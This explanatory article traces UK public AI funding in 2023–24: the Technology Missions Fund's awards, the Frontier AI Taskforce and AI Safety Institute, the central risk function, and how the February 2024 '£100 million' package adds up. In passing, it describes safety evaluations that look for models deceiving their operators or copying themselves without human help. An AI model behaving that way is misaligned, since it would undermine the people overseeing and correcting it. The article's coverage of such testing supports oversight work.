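# The UK Technology Missions Fund and the £100 million AI package of February 2024

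## The fund and its AI programme before February 2024

The Technology Missions Fund is a £320 million British public fund for artificial intelligence (AI), engineering biology, quantum technologies and telecommunications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research and innovation, runs it. On 6 February 2024 the government announced "over £100 million" for AI research and for regulators. The fund supplied £19 million of this, for 21 business projects, according to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*. A single research council, not the fund, provided £80 million for the nine AI research hubs in the same announcement, according to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*.

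### UKRI and the 2023 white paper

UKRI consists of seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, plus Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computer science, paid for the hubs. UKRI answers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023.

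On 29 March 2023, weeks after DSIT was created, the government published a white paper on how it meant to regulate AI. The plan centred on five principles. *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets them out. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, and suitably transparent and explainable. They should also treat people fairly, and it should be clear who is accountable for them. The last principle, contestability and redress, means that people should have a way to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

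The government proposed that existing regulators apply the principles in their own fields, without a new AI law or a statutory duty to apply them. *UK Government White Paper on AI*, a commentary written while the EU was still debating its AI Act, contrasts this with the EU's plan for one law across all sectors. Because separate regulators can easily interpret the same principle differently, the white paper also proposed a central function inside government to, in DSIT's words, "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the framework. The government consulted on these proposals and responded in February 2024 with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, command paper CP 1019.

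The UK government mentioned the fund only briefly in the white paper, listing £110 million for "our AI Tech Missions Fund" among its recent announcements in the foreword. It had therefore announced the money before the regulatory plan, and UKRI had opened several of the competitions for it earlier still, between December 2022 and February 2023.

### What the fund was for

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State at DSIT, told Parliament about the fund in March 2023. Her *Science and Technology Update* put £250 million for "technology missions" in AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology first among the investments that would start the government's new Science and Technology Framework. According to *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK’s world-leading position* (2023), a UKRI release reposted by the Henry Royce Institute, AI would get £110 million and the other two fields £70 million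 each. UKRI expected private investors to match the whole £250 million.

George Freeman, a minister at DSIT, complained in the same release that Britain had led the science for 40 years and then lost the industrial investment to competitors. The fund was meant to prevent this from happening again in the new fields. UKRI later added £70 million for future telecommunications, which brought the total to £320 million.

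UKRI budgeted the money over three financial years, from 2022–23 to 2024–25. All nine of its councils take part, along with DSIT, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Quantum Computing Centre. A Programme and Governance Board oversees the fund, and its chair, Kedar Pandya, is also an executive director at EPSRC. EPSRC and Innovate UK deliver the AI awards. This overlap may be why people so often attribute EPSRC's own hubs to the fund.

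UKRI set four aims for AI. It wanted to use AI in sectors such as transport, energy and agriculture to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2% by 2030, and to increase the use of AI in healthcare by the same year. It also wanted to raise productivity by 20% in industries that used little AI, such as construction. The fourth aim, which applied across the other three, was "responsible and trustworthy AI", meaning research and tools to make AI in use fair, transparent, accountable and reliable. UKRI justified this aim partly on commercial grounds, arguing that AI that reflects human values would earn the public's trust and that this would increase adoption. The four aims did not cover the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as misuse and loss of control. The government made a separate body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, responsible for those.

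In April 2023 Innovate UK (2023) launched BridgeAI, a £100 million programme to help businesses adopt AI in agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries. Trias Gkikopoulos of Innovate UK wrote in the construction magazine PBC Today that the Technology Missions Fund would provide £65 million of this for competitive grants, and the other £35 million would pay for training, advice and networks. The £35 million comes from BridgeAI's core budget, so only the £65 million is part of the fund's £110 million for AI.

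### Where the £110 million went

UKRI gives only a total for the £110 million, so a breakdown has to come from its separate announcements. The earliest awards date from London Tech Week in June 2023. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* announced £31 million for a consortium called Responsible AI UK, £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in businesses, and £13 million for 13 projects on net zero, the target of ending the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The other £8 million paid for two Turing AI fellowships at Oxford, under a separate scheme.

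UKRI now counts seven net-zero projects for the same £13 million. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* lists 13 grants because some projects are split into separate grants for each university. Imperial College London, Edinburgh, Cambridge and Oxford, for example, each hold a grant for the same work on energy and transport systems. Aberystwyth, Lincoln and Southampton share a project on breeding miscanthus, a biofuel crop. The largest grant, almost £2.5 million, went to Leicester for computer models of land use.

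In August 2023 the fund awarded another £13 million to 22 health projects. Under the terms of the call, given in C2D3's *Artificial intelligence innovation to accelerate health research*, a project could cost up to £750,000 and UKRI would pay 80%, so the largest possible grant was £600,000. Seven of the 22 grants listed in UKRI's *£13 million for 22 AI for health research projects* reached that limit. Most of the teams were building tools for diagnosis, prediction or surgery. A Birmingham project, closer to a regulator's concerns, aimed to work out how much data researchers need to develop and validate a reliable and fair prediction model. The listed grants add up to about £12.3 million, slightly less than the £13 million in the title. Elsewhere in the release, UKRI gave higher figures for some of the projects (£640,000 instead of £596,000 for one at Oxford) and did not explain the difference.

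More funding followed that autumn, a few weeks before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit. UKRI's *£37m funding boost for AI projects ahead of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) announced money for AI adoption rather than safety research. Of the £37 million, £5 million went to 100 small feasibility projects, including a system for sorting textile waste and another for designing foam packaging for artworks. The remaining £32 million was for a new competition in BridgeAI's four sectors, and UKRI's *AI projects backed by £32 million to turbocharge productivity* reports 98 winners.

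The remaining two awards with published sums came later. In May 2024, the fund added £4 million for work on responsible AI, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The other award, described in UKRI's *Over £7 million awarded to help AI boost growth in the UK*, was for 120 trials of AI tools, mostly in small businesses.

| Award | Headline sum | Probable share from the fund |
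|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK | £31m | £15m |
| Trustworthy AI, phase 1 (42 studies) | £2m | £2m |
| Trustworthy AI, phase 2 (21 projects) | £19m | £19m |
| Further responsible AI work | £4m | £4m |
| Net zero (7 projects, 13 grants) | £13m | £13m |
| Health (22 projects) | £13m | £13m |
| BridgeAI feasibility projects (100) | £5m | £5m |
| BridgeAI collaborative projects (98) | £32m | £32m |
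| BridgeAI trials (120) | £7m | £7m |
| Total | £126m | £110m |

The headline sums come to £16 million more than the fund had for AI. Responsible AI UK probably accounts for the excess. UKRI said in May 2024 that both the fund and EPSRC were backing the consortium, and UKRI's original call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, suggests how they may have split the funding. It offered £10 million over the first two years, with a possible further £5 million in the second. Those two years ended in March 2025, as did the fund's budget. The call offered another £15 million for the last three years, mainly for research within EPSRC's remit "due to the source of the funding". If the fund paid for the first two years and EPSRC for the rest, the awards add up to £110 million, and the five lines that Innovate UK delivered through BridgeAI come to £65 million, the figure Gkikopoulos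 gave.

These numbers are rounded, so the close match could be partly luck. No figure has been found for the actual split of the Responsible AI UK grant, or for the cost of Innovate UK's *TMF AI ICURe* (2026), a set of courses the fund paid for in 2025–26 to help researchers turn responsible-AI work into companies. Any administrative costs are also missing.

By this count, about £40 million, a little over a third of the AI money, went to responsible or trustworthy AI. Another £44 million helped businesses to adopt AI, and £26 million went to health and net zero. In a 2025 brochure, UKRI nevertheless labelled the entire £110 million as investment "towards developing responsible and trustworthy AI". That label is generous, since the money also funded work on a better way of packing artworks.

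### Responsible AI UK

The largest of these awards went to a consortium that gives out grants itself and is led by Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton. UKRI had asked applicants for a "leadership team" that would commission research and training, write white papers, and connect AI projects that the councils had until then funded piecemeal. UKRI suggested splitting the initial money roughly equally between the team and its own research, further research by the consortium, and small competitions open to others. The grant runs to March 2028.

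UKRI also wanted the consortium to influence policy and technical standards, and it expected government departments to take part as partners or in its governance. Of the parts of the fund's AI programme, Responsible AI UK therefore has the most direct way to influence regulation, though only through evidence and advice, since neither it nor UKRI is a regulator.

Its three main projects each have about £3.5 million, and the £10.5 million total came from the fund's share of the grant. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads one on law enforcement, where uncertain output from an AI tool can feed into other people's decisions and lead to a miscarriage of justice. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London studies the limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in medical and legal use. Simone Stumpf's team at the University of Glasgow is building tools that let people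 without AI training audit a system for bias and invented facts.

By August 2025, RAi UK (2025) had counted 157 publications and 36 cases of influence on policy across its research community. Researchers report their own results, so these figures are better evidence of activity than of effect. The consortium also answered government consultations on copyright and on a self-assessment tool for companies using AI. Ramchurn was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts of the risks of advanced AI.

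### The Accelerating Trustworthy AI competition

The £19 million announced in February 2024 came from a competition that Innovate UK opened on 12 December 2022, three months before Donelan announced the fund. Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI* offered up to £21 million over two phases. Phase 1 had £2 million, which left up to £19 million for phase 2 if the Treasury and the business ministry of the day approved the spending.

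Phase 1 was open to UK-registered businesses. A grant of between £25,000 and £50,000 covered all the eligible costs of a feasibility study, which could last up to three months and had to end by 31 July 2023. Applicants had to work on at least one stage of making an AI system: data preparation, modelling, evaluation or deployment. Finding partners could account for up to 40% of the costs, because the study had to produce a consortium as well as a technical plan. The consortium had to include at least two small or medium-sized businesses that would use the product, one research organisation and one large organisation.

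The rules did not define "trusted and responsible" AI. UKRI was more specific when it announced the 42 winners in June 2023, saying their tools would help people assess AI systems for governance, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, interpretability, privacy and security. Explainability and interpretability both concern whether a person can understand why a system produced a given output. Most of the list closely matches the white paper's principles, but it omits contestability and redress, so a tool could satisfy every item without giving anyone a way to appeal against an AI decision.

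Innovate UK chose the winners largely as it would for any business grant. Assessors scored ten answers on topics such as the need for the product, the team, the target market, the route to profit, project management and value for money. The questions mentioned regulation as a possible reason for a project and a possible risk to it, but applicants did not have to explain how a regulator might use the result. A firm could still build something useful to regulators, since a company that has to show its system is fair needs a way to test it, but the competition did not select for that.

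Only phase 1 winners could enter phase 2. Innovate UK would invite each consortium to propose a 12-month project, costing between £700,000 and £1.2 million, to build what its study had outlined. Half of them won funding. The 21 projects shared £19 million, an average of about £900,000 each, and involved more than 116 businesses and research organisations, according to UKRI.

In June 2023, UKRI announced that successful feasibility projects would go on to receive a share of "an additional £19 million". The sum and purpose had not changed by February 2024, and only the list of winners was new.

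## The Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the central risk function

While Innovate UK was running its competition for trustworthy AI, the government began separately funding work on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The money went to a research team in DSIT that began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. DSIT also set up a central risk function to track AI risks across the economy.

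### From taskforce to institute

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Donelan announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The Taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic and reported directly to Sunak and Donelan.

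Ministers initially wanted the taskforce to give the UK its own capability in foundation models and to encourage their wide use. Safety was not yet its main purpose. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services within six months. Ministers valued safety largely because businesses and the public would not adopt AI they distrusted, and UKRI made the same commercial argument for responsible AI.

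In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth found one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and from AI safety organisations.

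The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It worried, for example, that a model good at writing software could help attackers break into computers, and that one good at biology could make biological threats worse. In September, ministers were still telling Parliament that the £100 million was for a taskforce to help the UK "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

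The Taskforce also brought in outside specialists. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, would study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity. Hogarth (2023) reported that by 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations and a research team three times its earlier size.

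Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government launched it a week later at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit planned to work towards common methods of testing models and to share results where they safely could. The UK government presented the Institute as its contribution to this work.

According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and testing, with Hogarth still as chair. The Taskforce's other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as policy work. DSIT nevertheless cited the whole £100 million as proof that the UK was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Less than that probably went to safety, given the money's original purpose and the fact that two of the Taskforce's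 three jobs were not safety research.

The research team kept growing. By its third progress report, after almost eight months of work, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. It had also begun to test advanced models before their release.

### Where the £100 million came from

When the government announced the £100 million, it did not say which budget the money would come from. The best evidence is a memorandum on DSIT's 2024–25 budget, which lists "transfers from other government departments" in support of the April 2023 announcement (DSIT, 2024). It also records a £6.5 million increase in what "several departments" were contributing to the Institute. DSIT did not name the departments in either entry or give a total for the transfers.

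The money almost certainly did not come from the Technology Missions Fund. UKRI gets its budget from DSIT, so a payment from the fund would not have been a transfer from another department. *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), a parliamentary answer on the government's AI spending, lists £100 million for BridgeAI and £100 million for the Taskforce as separate items. The fund's known awards also appear to use up its £110 million for AI. However, the government does not appear to have published a full breakdown of the Taskforce's money.

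DSIT later promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the Institute could show it still needed the money. This funding would come from the government's overall spending on research and development, which also pays for UKRI, so the two lines of spending became slightly more connected.

### What the Institute was to do

In the response, DSIT gave the Institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational research on AI safety, and exchanging information with other organisations.

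An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how well its safeguards work. DSIT initially planned four kinds. Tests of "dual-use" capabilities would measure how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime or develop a biological or chemical weapon. Tests of societal impact would cover harms such as discrimination, manipulation and loss of privacy. In security tests, researchers would try to break a system's safeguards. The fourth kind would look for signs that people could lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

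Part of the foundational research aimed to improve these tests. DSIT was concerned about what it called the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate what a system can do. It also wanted researchers to develop practical tools, such as ways to check training data for bias, and to work on safety problems that companies were neglecting.

AI developers had few clear ways to share what they knew with the government, and competition law and commercial secrecy limited what they could tell each other. DSIT hoped the Institute could act as a trusted intermediary for voluntary information exchange.

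The Institute is not a regulator, and DSIT gave it no responsibility for decisions about releasing a model. It also does not certify any system as safe. DSIT doubted that the available techniques could support such a certificate, since a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot easily prove that none exists.

If researchers found a dangerous capability, they would discuss possible fixes with the developer and work with the rest of government, but they could not order the developer to act. The tests also depended on goodwill, because leading AI companies had only pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their models. DSIT acknowledged in the response that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary measures would be much harder to manage if more firms built highly capable systems.

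### The central risk function

The white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, which works poorly when a risk crosses several of their fields or falls between them. DSIT addressed this problem with the central risk function, which already existed when the Institute opened in November 2023. By the time of the response, DSIT had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks across sectors and assess whether action by the government and regulators was working.

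The central risk function's main product would be a register of AI risks across the whole economy, which regulators, government departments and outside groups could use. DSIT called this "a single source of truth on AI risks". In February 2024 the register was still a plan, and DSIT intended to consult on it later that year. It was also considering a risk management framework like the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gives organisations a common method for handling AI risks.

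The register was also supposed to help the government find gaps between regulators. DSIT illustrated one gap with a hypothetical example. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model. The developer had trained the model on biased employment data, and the tool unfairly rejects a well-qualified applicant. The accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it built neither the tool nor the model. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could also act against the firm. It would be hard to use either law against the developer whose model caused the problem.

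DSIT wanted the Institute to supply the central risk function with up-to-date findings about advanced models. In the recruitment case, the Institute might discover the bias by testing the underlying model. The risk function could then record the bias, work out which regulators it affected and identify any part of the problem that no regulator could deal with. It could report such a gap to ministers but could not close it. DSIT admitted that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules on the developers of the most powerful models, and it put off legislation until it understood the risks better.

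DSIT's AI staff grew from about 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, and the department planned to have over 270 in 2024. These figures combine the Institute's staff with the department's AI policy staff, so they do not show how many people worked on the register.

### How frontier safety differs from responsible AI

Researchers in the Institute's field, often called frontier safety, start from a highly capable model and study what it could do, whoever uses it. The Institute's remit also includes narrower systems with a high potential for harm. The responsible-AI research that the fund supported usually starts from a particular use. Oswald's project on law enforcement, for example, looks at how people act on the output of a tool that may be fairly simple.

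Universities and businesses carry out the fund's projects, while the AI Safety Institute employs its own researchers as government staff. However, Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, kept his post at Oxford, and the Institute planned to support outside researchers as well as do research in-house.

Winners of a UKRI competition receive a fixed sum for a fixed period, whereas the Institute receives an annual budget, does not have to compete for each project, and can hire people or change its priorities as new models appear. Its spending goes through DSIT's accounts, under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department.

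Access to models is probably the largest practical difference. A business that builds an AI auditing tool can usually test it on its own system or a customer's. The Institute needs access to models that only a few companies have, sometimes before release, and its research plans fail if those companies refuse. The government therefore has a reason to negotiate access centrally, which a consortium with a three-month grant could hardly do.

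The subjects overlap much more. The Institute's planned tests for bias, discrimination and privacy harms would fit easily into a responsible-AI programme. DSIT said the tests would build on work by Responsible AI UK and Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme of the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The Institute also appointed Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its research on societal impacts.

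The fund's trustworthy-AI competition also overlapped with frontier research, since it covered tools for assessing safety, security and interpretability. Interpretability can serve different purposes, however, as a business may want to explain a decision to a customer, while a frontier researcher may want to know whether a model is deceiving its operators. Some methods could serve both purposes, and DSIT said the Institute should support private companies that test AI instead of competing with them. However, the department did not set up a formal route for tools from the competition to reach the Institute.

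### The argument over separate bodies

Supporters of a dedicated government team argued that nobody else could do its work properly. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not check the results. The Frontier AI Taskforce warned that without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge and could cause legal problems for a private company. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

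A separate team could also work faster. The fund's trustworthy-AI competition opened in December 2022, and UKRI announced the winners of its main phase almost 14 months later. In about half that time, the government appointed Hogarth, recruited researchers, turned the Taskforce into an institute and began testing. The comparison is a little unfair to UKRI, which had to run an open competition in two stages and did not report directly to the Prime Minister, but it shows why ministers would not want to rely on grants to keep up with new models.

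DSIT's own account of the risks gives one reason not to study models and their effects in separate organisations. In the response, it described how bias in a single general-purpose model could lead to discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment. Separating the work divides this problem between two organisations, and the central risk function then has to combine their findings, which would be difficult even if the register were finished.

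The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches the effects of data and AI on society, also complained that policy focused too much on the most advanced systems. People can lose a job or a loan because of much simpler software, and existing regulators would have to handle most of those cases. The Taskforce had received £100 million, while the February 2024 package gave regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills and tools. Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, asked whether the £10 million would satisfy critics who thought the government had been "too slow" to equip regulators.

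DSIT took the opposite view in the response, arguing that frontier risks needed their own staff and money because the regulators could not cover them. It still thought that regulating AI by its use was best for the large majority of systems, but said that highly capable general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. A hospital or employer that uses such a model may be unable to find or fix its flaws. On this reasoning, money for frontier testing fills a gap in the regulator-led system that would have remained if existing regulators had received the money instead.

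DSIT also denied ignoring present harms. Its response described work on jobs, copyright, discrimination and elections, and DSIT said that its list was not meant to "prioritise certain risks over others". When it founded the AI Safety Institute, it had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work on societal impacts it would build on. This evidence answers the charge of neglect better than the complaint about balance, because a list of activities does not show how much money or staff time each one gets.

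The case for a government tester is strongest for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where the work requires secret information or early access to models. It is weaker for bias and discrimination, which university researchers can study without security clearance if companies let them use the models. DSIT complained that advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society".

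## What the £100 million announced on 6 February 2024 consisted of

On 6 February 2024, DSIT published its response to the white paper consultation, which announced "over £100 million" for AI research and for regulators. The government's press release that day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, led with the same sum. UKRI also published *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* that day. The three documents together describe six items worth £127.6 million in total.

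| Recipient | Purpose | Payer | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine university-led AI research hubs | Foundations of AI, and its use in science, healthcare and other fields | EPSRC | £80m | £80m |
| Researchers and innovators in the UK and US | Responsible AI, and AI for science | International Science Partnerships Fund | £9m | £89m |
| UK regulators | AI skills, research and tools | Government (budget not named) | £10m | £99m |
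| Ten BRAID scoping studies | Defining responsible AI in particular sectors | AHRC | £2m | £101m |
| 21 trustworthy-AI projects | Helping businesses adopt trusted and responsible AI | Technology Missions Fund | £19m | £120m |
| BRAID's second phase | Demonstrator projects, fellowships and training | AHRC | £7.6m | £127.6m |

### How the headline adds up

The government does not appear to have published an itemised total, so any account of how it reached "over £100 million" is an inference. In the press release, it put "nearly £90 million" towards the hubs and the US partnership, which matches their combined £89 million. The £10 million for regulators brings the sum to £99 million, and the ten BRAID studies bring it to £101 million. The total therefore exceeds £100 million without the Technology Missions Fund. Adding the fund's £19 million gives £120 million, and BRAID's second phase, which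 the press release omits, makes up the rest. The £9 million for the US partnership appears twice in the press release, first within the "nearly £90 million" and again further down, so it is easy to double-count.

UKRI's own £100 million is made up differently. Its announcement covers the hubs, the US partnership and both parts of BRAID, which come to £98.6 million. It leaves out the money for regulators and does not mention the fund, although the fund belongs to UKRI. The two versions have £91 million in common, and both reach about £100 million without counting the £19 million.

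This suggests that officials left the fund out of the headline figure, since including it would have let them announce a larger total of £120 million. The evidence is not conclusive, because "over £100 million" also describes £120 million and the press release lists the fund's projects with everything else. The £19 million was certainly in the package, but it is much less clear whether anyone counted it towards the £100 million.

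The AI Safety Institute's £100 million was separate from this package, which also came to about £100 million. The government said in the press release that the new measures "sit alongside" the investment in the institute.

### The fund's place in the response

DSIT mentioned the fund in paragraph 19 of the response, where it reported progress on the central function and divided the work into eight strands:

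- risk assessment, which is the job of the central risk function
- regulator capabilities, which includes the £10 million
- regulator powers, a review of gaps in what regulators can legally do
- coordination, through a steering committee due by spring 2024
- research and innovation
- ease of compliance, through a pilot advice service for businesses
- public trust, through technical standards and methods for checking AI systems
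- monitoring and evaluation of the whole framework

The fund comes under research and innovation. Four regulators run the advice service in the sixth strand, which is called the "AI and Digital Hub" but is unrelated to the nine research hubs.

DSIT also said UKRI had promised to improve the links between regulators and the AI research it funds. Its examples of research that regulators could draw on were Responsible AI UK, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub, UKRI's centres for training PhD students in AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. For example, a medicines regulator that did not know how to test a diagnostic tool might get help from a university group that UKRI already funds.

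The promise is vague. DSIT set no budget or deadline for it and left it out of its list of next steps for 2024. DSIT applied it to existing programmes in paragraph 19, but to "future investments" in the executive summary. The fund is connected to the promise through Responsible AI UK, which the fund helps to pay for. DSIT did not name the 21 trustworthy-AI projects among its examples, and said their purpose was to speed up the adoption of trusted and responsible AI.

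DSIT described all this as building on a "previous commitment of £250 million" through the Technology Missions Fund. Only £110 million of that was for AI, though readers could easily assume that all of it was, because the document is about AI.

### The £10 million for regulators

Only £10 million of the package, about 8%, was for regulators themselves. DSIT wanted them to use it for research and practical tools, such as new technical methods of examining AI systems, and to work together where their fields overlapped.

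In the white paper, DSIT had proposed a central pool of AI experts for regulators to share, and most of those who answered the consultation question about it liked the idea. But regulators told DSIT that they needed skills and tools for their own fields, and support that respected their independence. DSIT therefore planned to deliver the money another way but had not settled how by February 2024. It said the fund should particularly help regulators with less experience of AI.

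The £10 million for regulators looks small given how many bodies might want a share. DSIT had asked 14 of them, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. An equal split would give each about £700,000, less than the average grant of £900,000 for a single project in the trustworthy-AI competition, though DSIT did not propose an equal split and some regulators already had specialist staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the amount fell "well short" of what the country spends on safety in other critical industries, which it put at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

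### What the nine hubs study

EPSRC chose the hubs through two competitions. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for up to six hubs, and UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for up to three. EPSRC funded the maximum number in both, and the two budgets add up to the £80 million announced. The grants last five years, so the nine hubs together cost EPSRC about £16 million a year.

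Some universities gave higher figures for their own hubs. EPSRC pays 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes overheads such as buildings as well as the direct cost of the research, and the institutions pay the rest. SES, a group of universities, described the chemistry hub as a £12 million project, the highest full cost the rules allowed for a science hub. EPSRC's share of that would be £9.6 million. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* credited EPSRC with £21 million for two hubs. EPSRC could have paid at most £19.2 million for any two hubs under the published rules, so Bristol's figure probably includes the institutions' share.

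The chemistry hub, AIchemy, is a good example of what the science hubs are for. Its leaders, at Liverpool and Imperial College London, thought relatively few British experimental chemists were using AI. Machine learning was more common in computational chemistry, but much of that work relied on off-the-shelf methods. According to the summary of the team's plans in EPSRC's *Artificial Intelligence hubs for Scientific and Engineering Research* (2023), AIchemy would start with six research projects, develop a common format for sharing chemical data and code, train chemists in AI and draw AI researchers into chemistry. Part of the work involves "closed-loop" robotics, in which a robot runs an experiment, then software analyses the result and chooses the next experiment for the robot to run, without waiting for a person.

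The APRIL hub at Edinburgh is developing AI tools for designing electronics, from new materials to complete microchips. CHAI, also at Edinburgh, works on cause and effect in healthcare data. For example, patients who get a strong drug may die more often because they were sicker to begin with, and a system that learned only the correlation could wrongly advise against the drug. Separating causation from correlation would make medical AI more accurate and safer.

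CHAI is one of several hubs with some bearing on safety in this everyday sense. The ProbAI hub at Lancaster studies how to build measures of uncertainty into AI, which could let a system flag uncertain cases for a person to check. Newcastle's hub works on "edge AI", which runs near the source of the data instead of in a distant data centre, and on protecting it from cyberattacks. The hub at University College London aims to give industry, scientists and government tools for building generative models responsibly. UKRI suggested four topics in its call for the mathematical hubs that matter to researchers who study advanced models: interpretability, robustness, algorithmic bias and verifiability (whether anyone can prove that a system behaves as intended).

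However, EPSRC did not set up the hubs as a safety programme. UKRI gave those topics only as examples and let applicants choose. For the science hubs, UKRI wanted "the development and adoption of new AI capabilities" across research fields. It expected every hub to follow principles of responsible innovation and consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". None of the nine published descriptions mentions testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, which was the Institute's job.

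Some of this research could add to the risks. In the response, DSIT warned that someone could misuse a model built for drug discovery to create harmful compounds. A rival chemistry proposal, led by Craig Butts at Bristol, promised "appropriate controls to prevent abuse of these systems". It passed the outline stage but did not become one of the nine hubs. EPSRC's one-page summary of AIchemy does not mention misuse. The team may well have dealt with it in the full proposal, but EPSRC evidently did not require every chemistry team to mention misuse in the summary.

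### BRAID and the partnership with the United States

The AHRC's BRAID programme is much smaller, but it is entirely about responsible AI. Its ten scoping studies received an average of £200,000 each and were to last six months. The AHRC wanted them to work out what responsible AI means in fields such as education, policing and the creative industries, and to recommend later research.

Some of the studies dealt with institutions that already had to make decisions about AI. Marion Oswald, who also leads the Responsible AI UK project on law enforcement, studied the committee that reviews the ethics of West Midlands Police's data projects. A team at Queen Mary University of London worked with creative workers on a way to assess how generative AI affects their rights and working conditions. Researchers at Sheffield worked with the Royal Armouries on using AI to present museum collections with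 a colonial history, where a system could easily repeat old biases. The Alan Turing Institute's study, the most directly useful to developers, aimed to turn an existing platform for setting out ethical arguments about a system into an open-source tool.

The further £7.6 million extends BRAID to 2027–28. It pays for larger projects that demonstrate responsible AI in practice, more fellowships, and training for professionals that AHRC would design with industry. The two sums total £9.6 million, the same as EPSRC's maximum contribution to a single science hub.

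The US partnership cost almost as much, at £9 million. The money came from DSIT's International Science Partnerships Fund, and EPSRC was to distribute it to joint teams of British and American researchers. The government called this a partnership "on responsible AI" in its press release, but DSIT and UKRI said elsewhere that it would cover safer and more trustworthy AI "as well as AI for scientific uses". They did not say how much would go to each, so the £9 million is an upper limit on what the partnership would spend on responsible AI. UKRI hoped the research would inform regulators and international discussions about governing AI.

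### How much of the money was new

PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that the £100 million was "existing funding". The history of the two largest items supports this.

The hubs were part of EPSRC's own delivery plan. By May 2023 it had published a list of 12 successful outline proposals for science hubs, including AIchemy and APRIL, so that the teams could look for partners. Full proposals were due by 8 June, followed by peer review and interviews. The winning projects had to begin by 1 February 2024, five days before ministers announced them. EPSRC had fixed this start date months earlier, although PoliticsHome understood that there was "no timeline yet" for setting up the hubs.

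UKRI had also already promised the fund's £19 million, in June 2023, for the same purpose. The hubs and the trustworthy-AI projects account for £99 million of the £127.6 million, so UKRI had already set aside more than three-quarters of the package, and the public mainly learned in February who had won that money.

The timing also makes it unlikely that this £99 million was a response to the consultation. The government consulted on the white paper for 12 weeks from the end of March 2023. EPSRC's deadline for full proposals fell before the consultation closed, and Innovate UK had opened the trustworthy-AI competition before the white paper was published. DSIT included these awards in its reply because they suited the policy.

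It is harder to judge whether the other £28.6 million was new money. The case is strongest for the £10 million for regulators, which DSIT called a new programme and which addressed a complaint many people had made in the consultation. But DSIT did not say where the £10 million came from, so it may have come from an existing budget. The US partnership drew on a science fund that DSIT already had. BRAID's second phase committed AHRC to several more years of spending on a programme that was already running.

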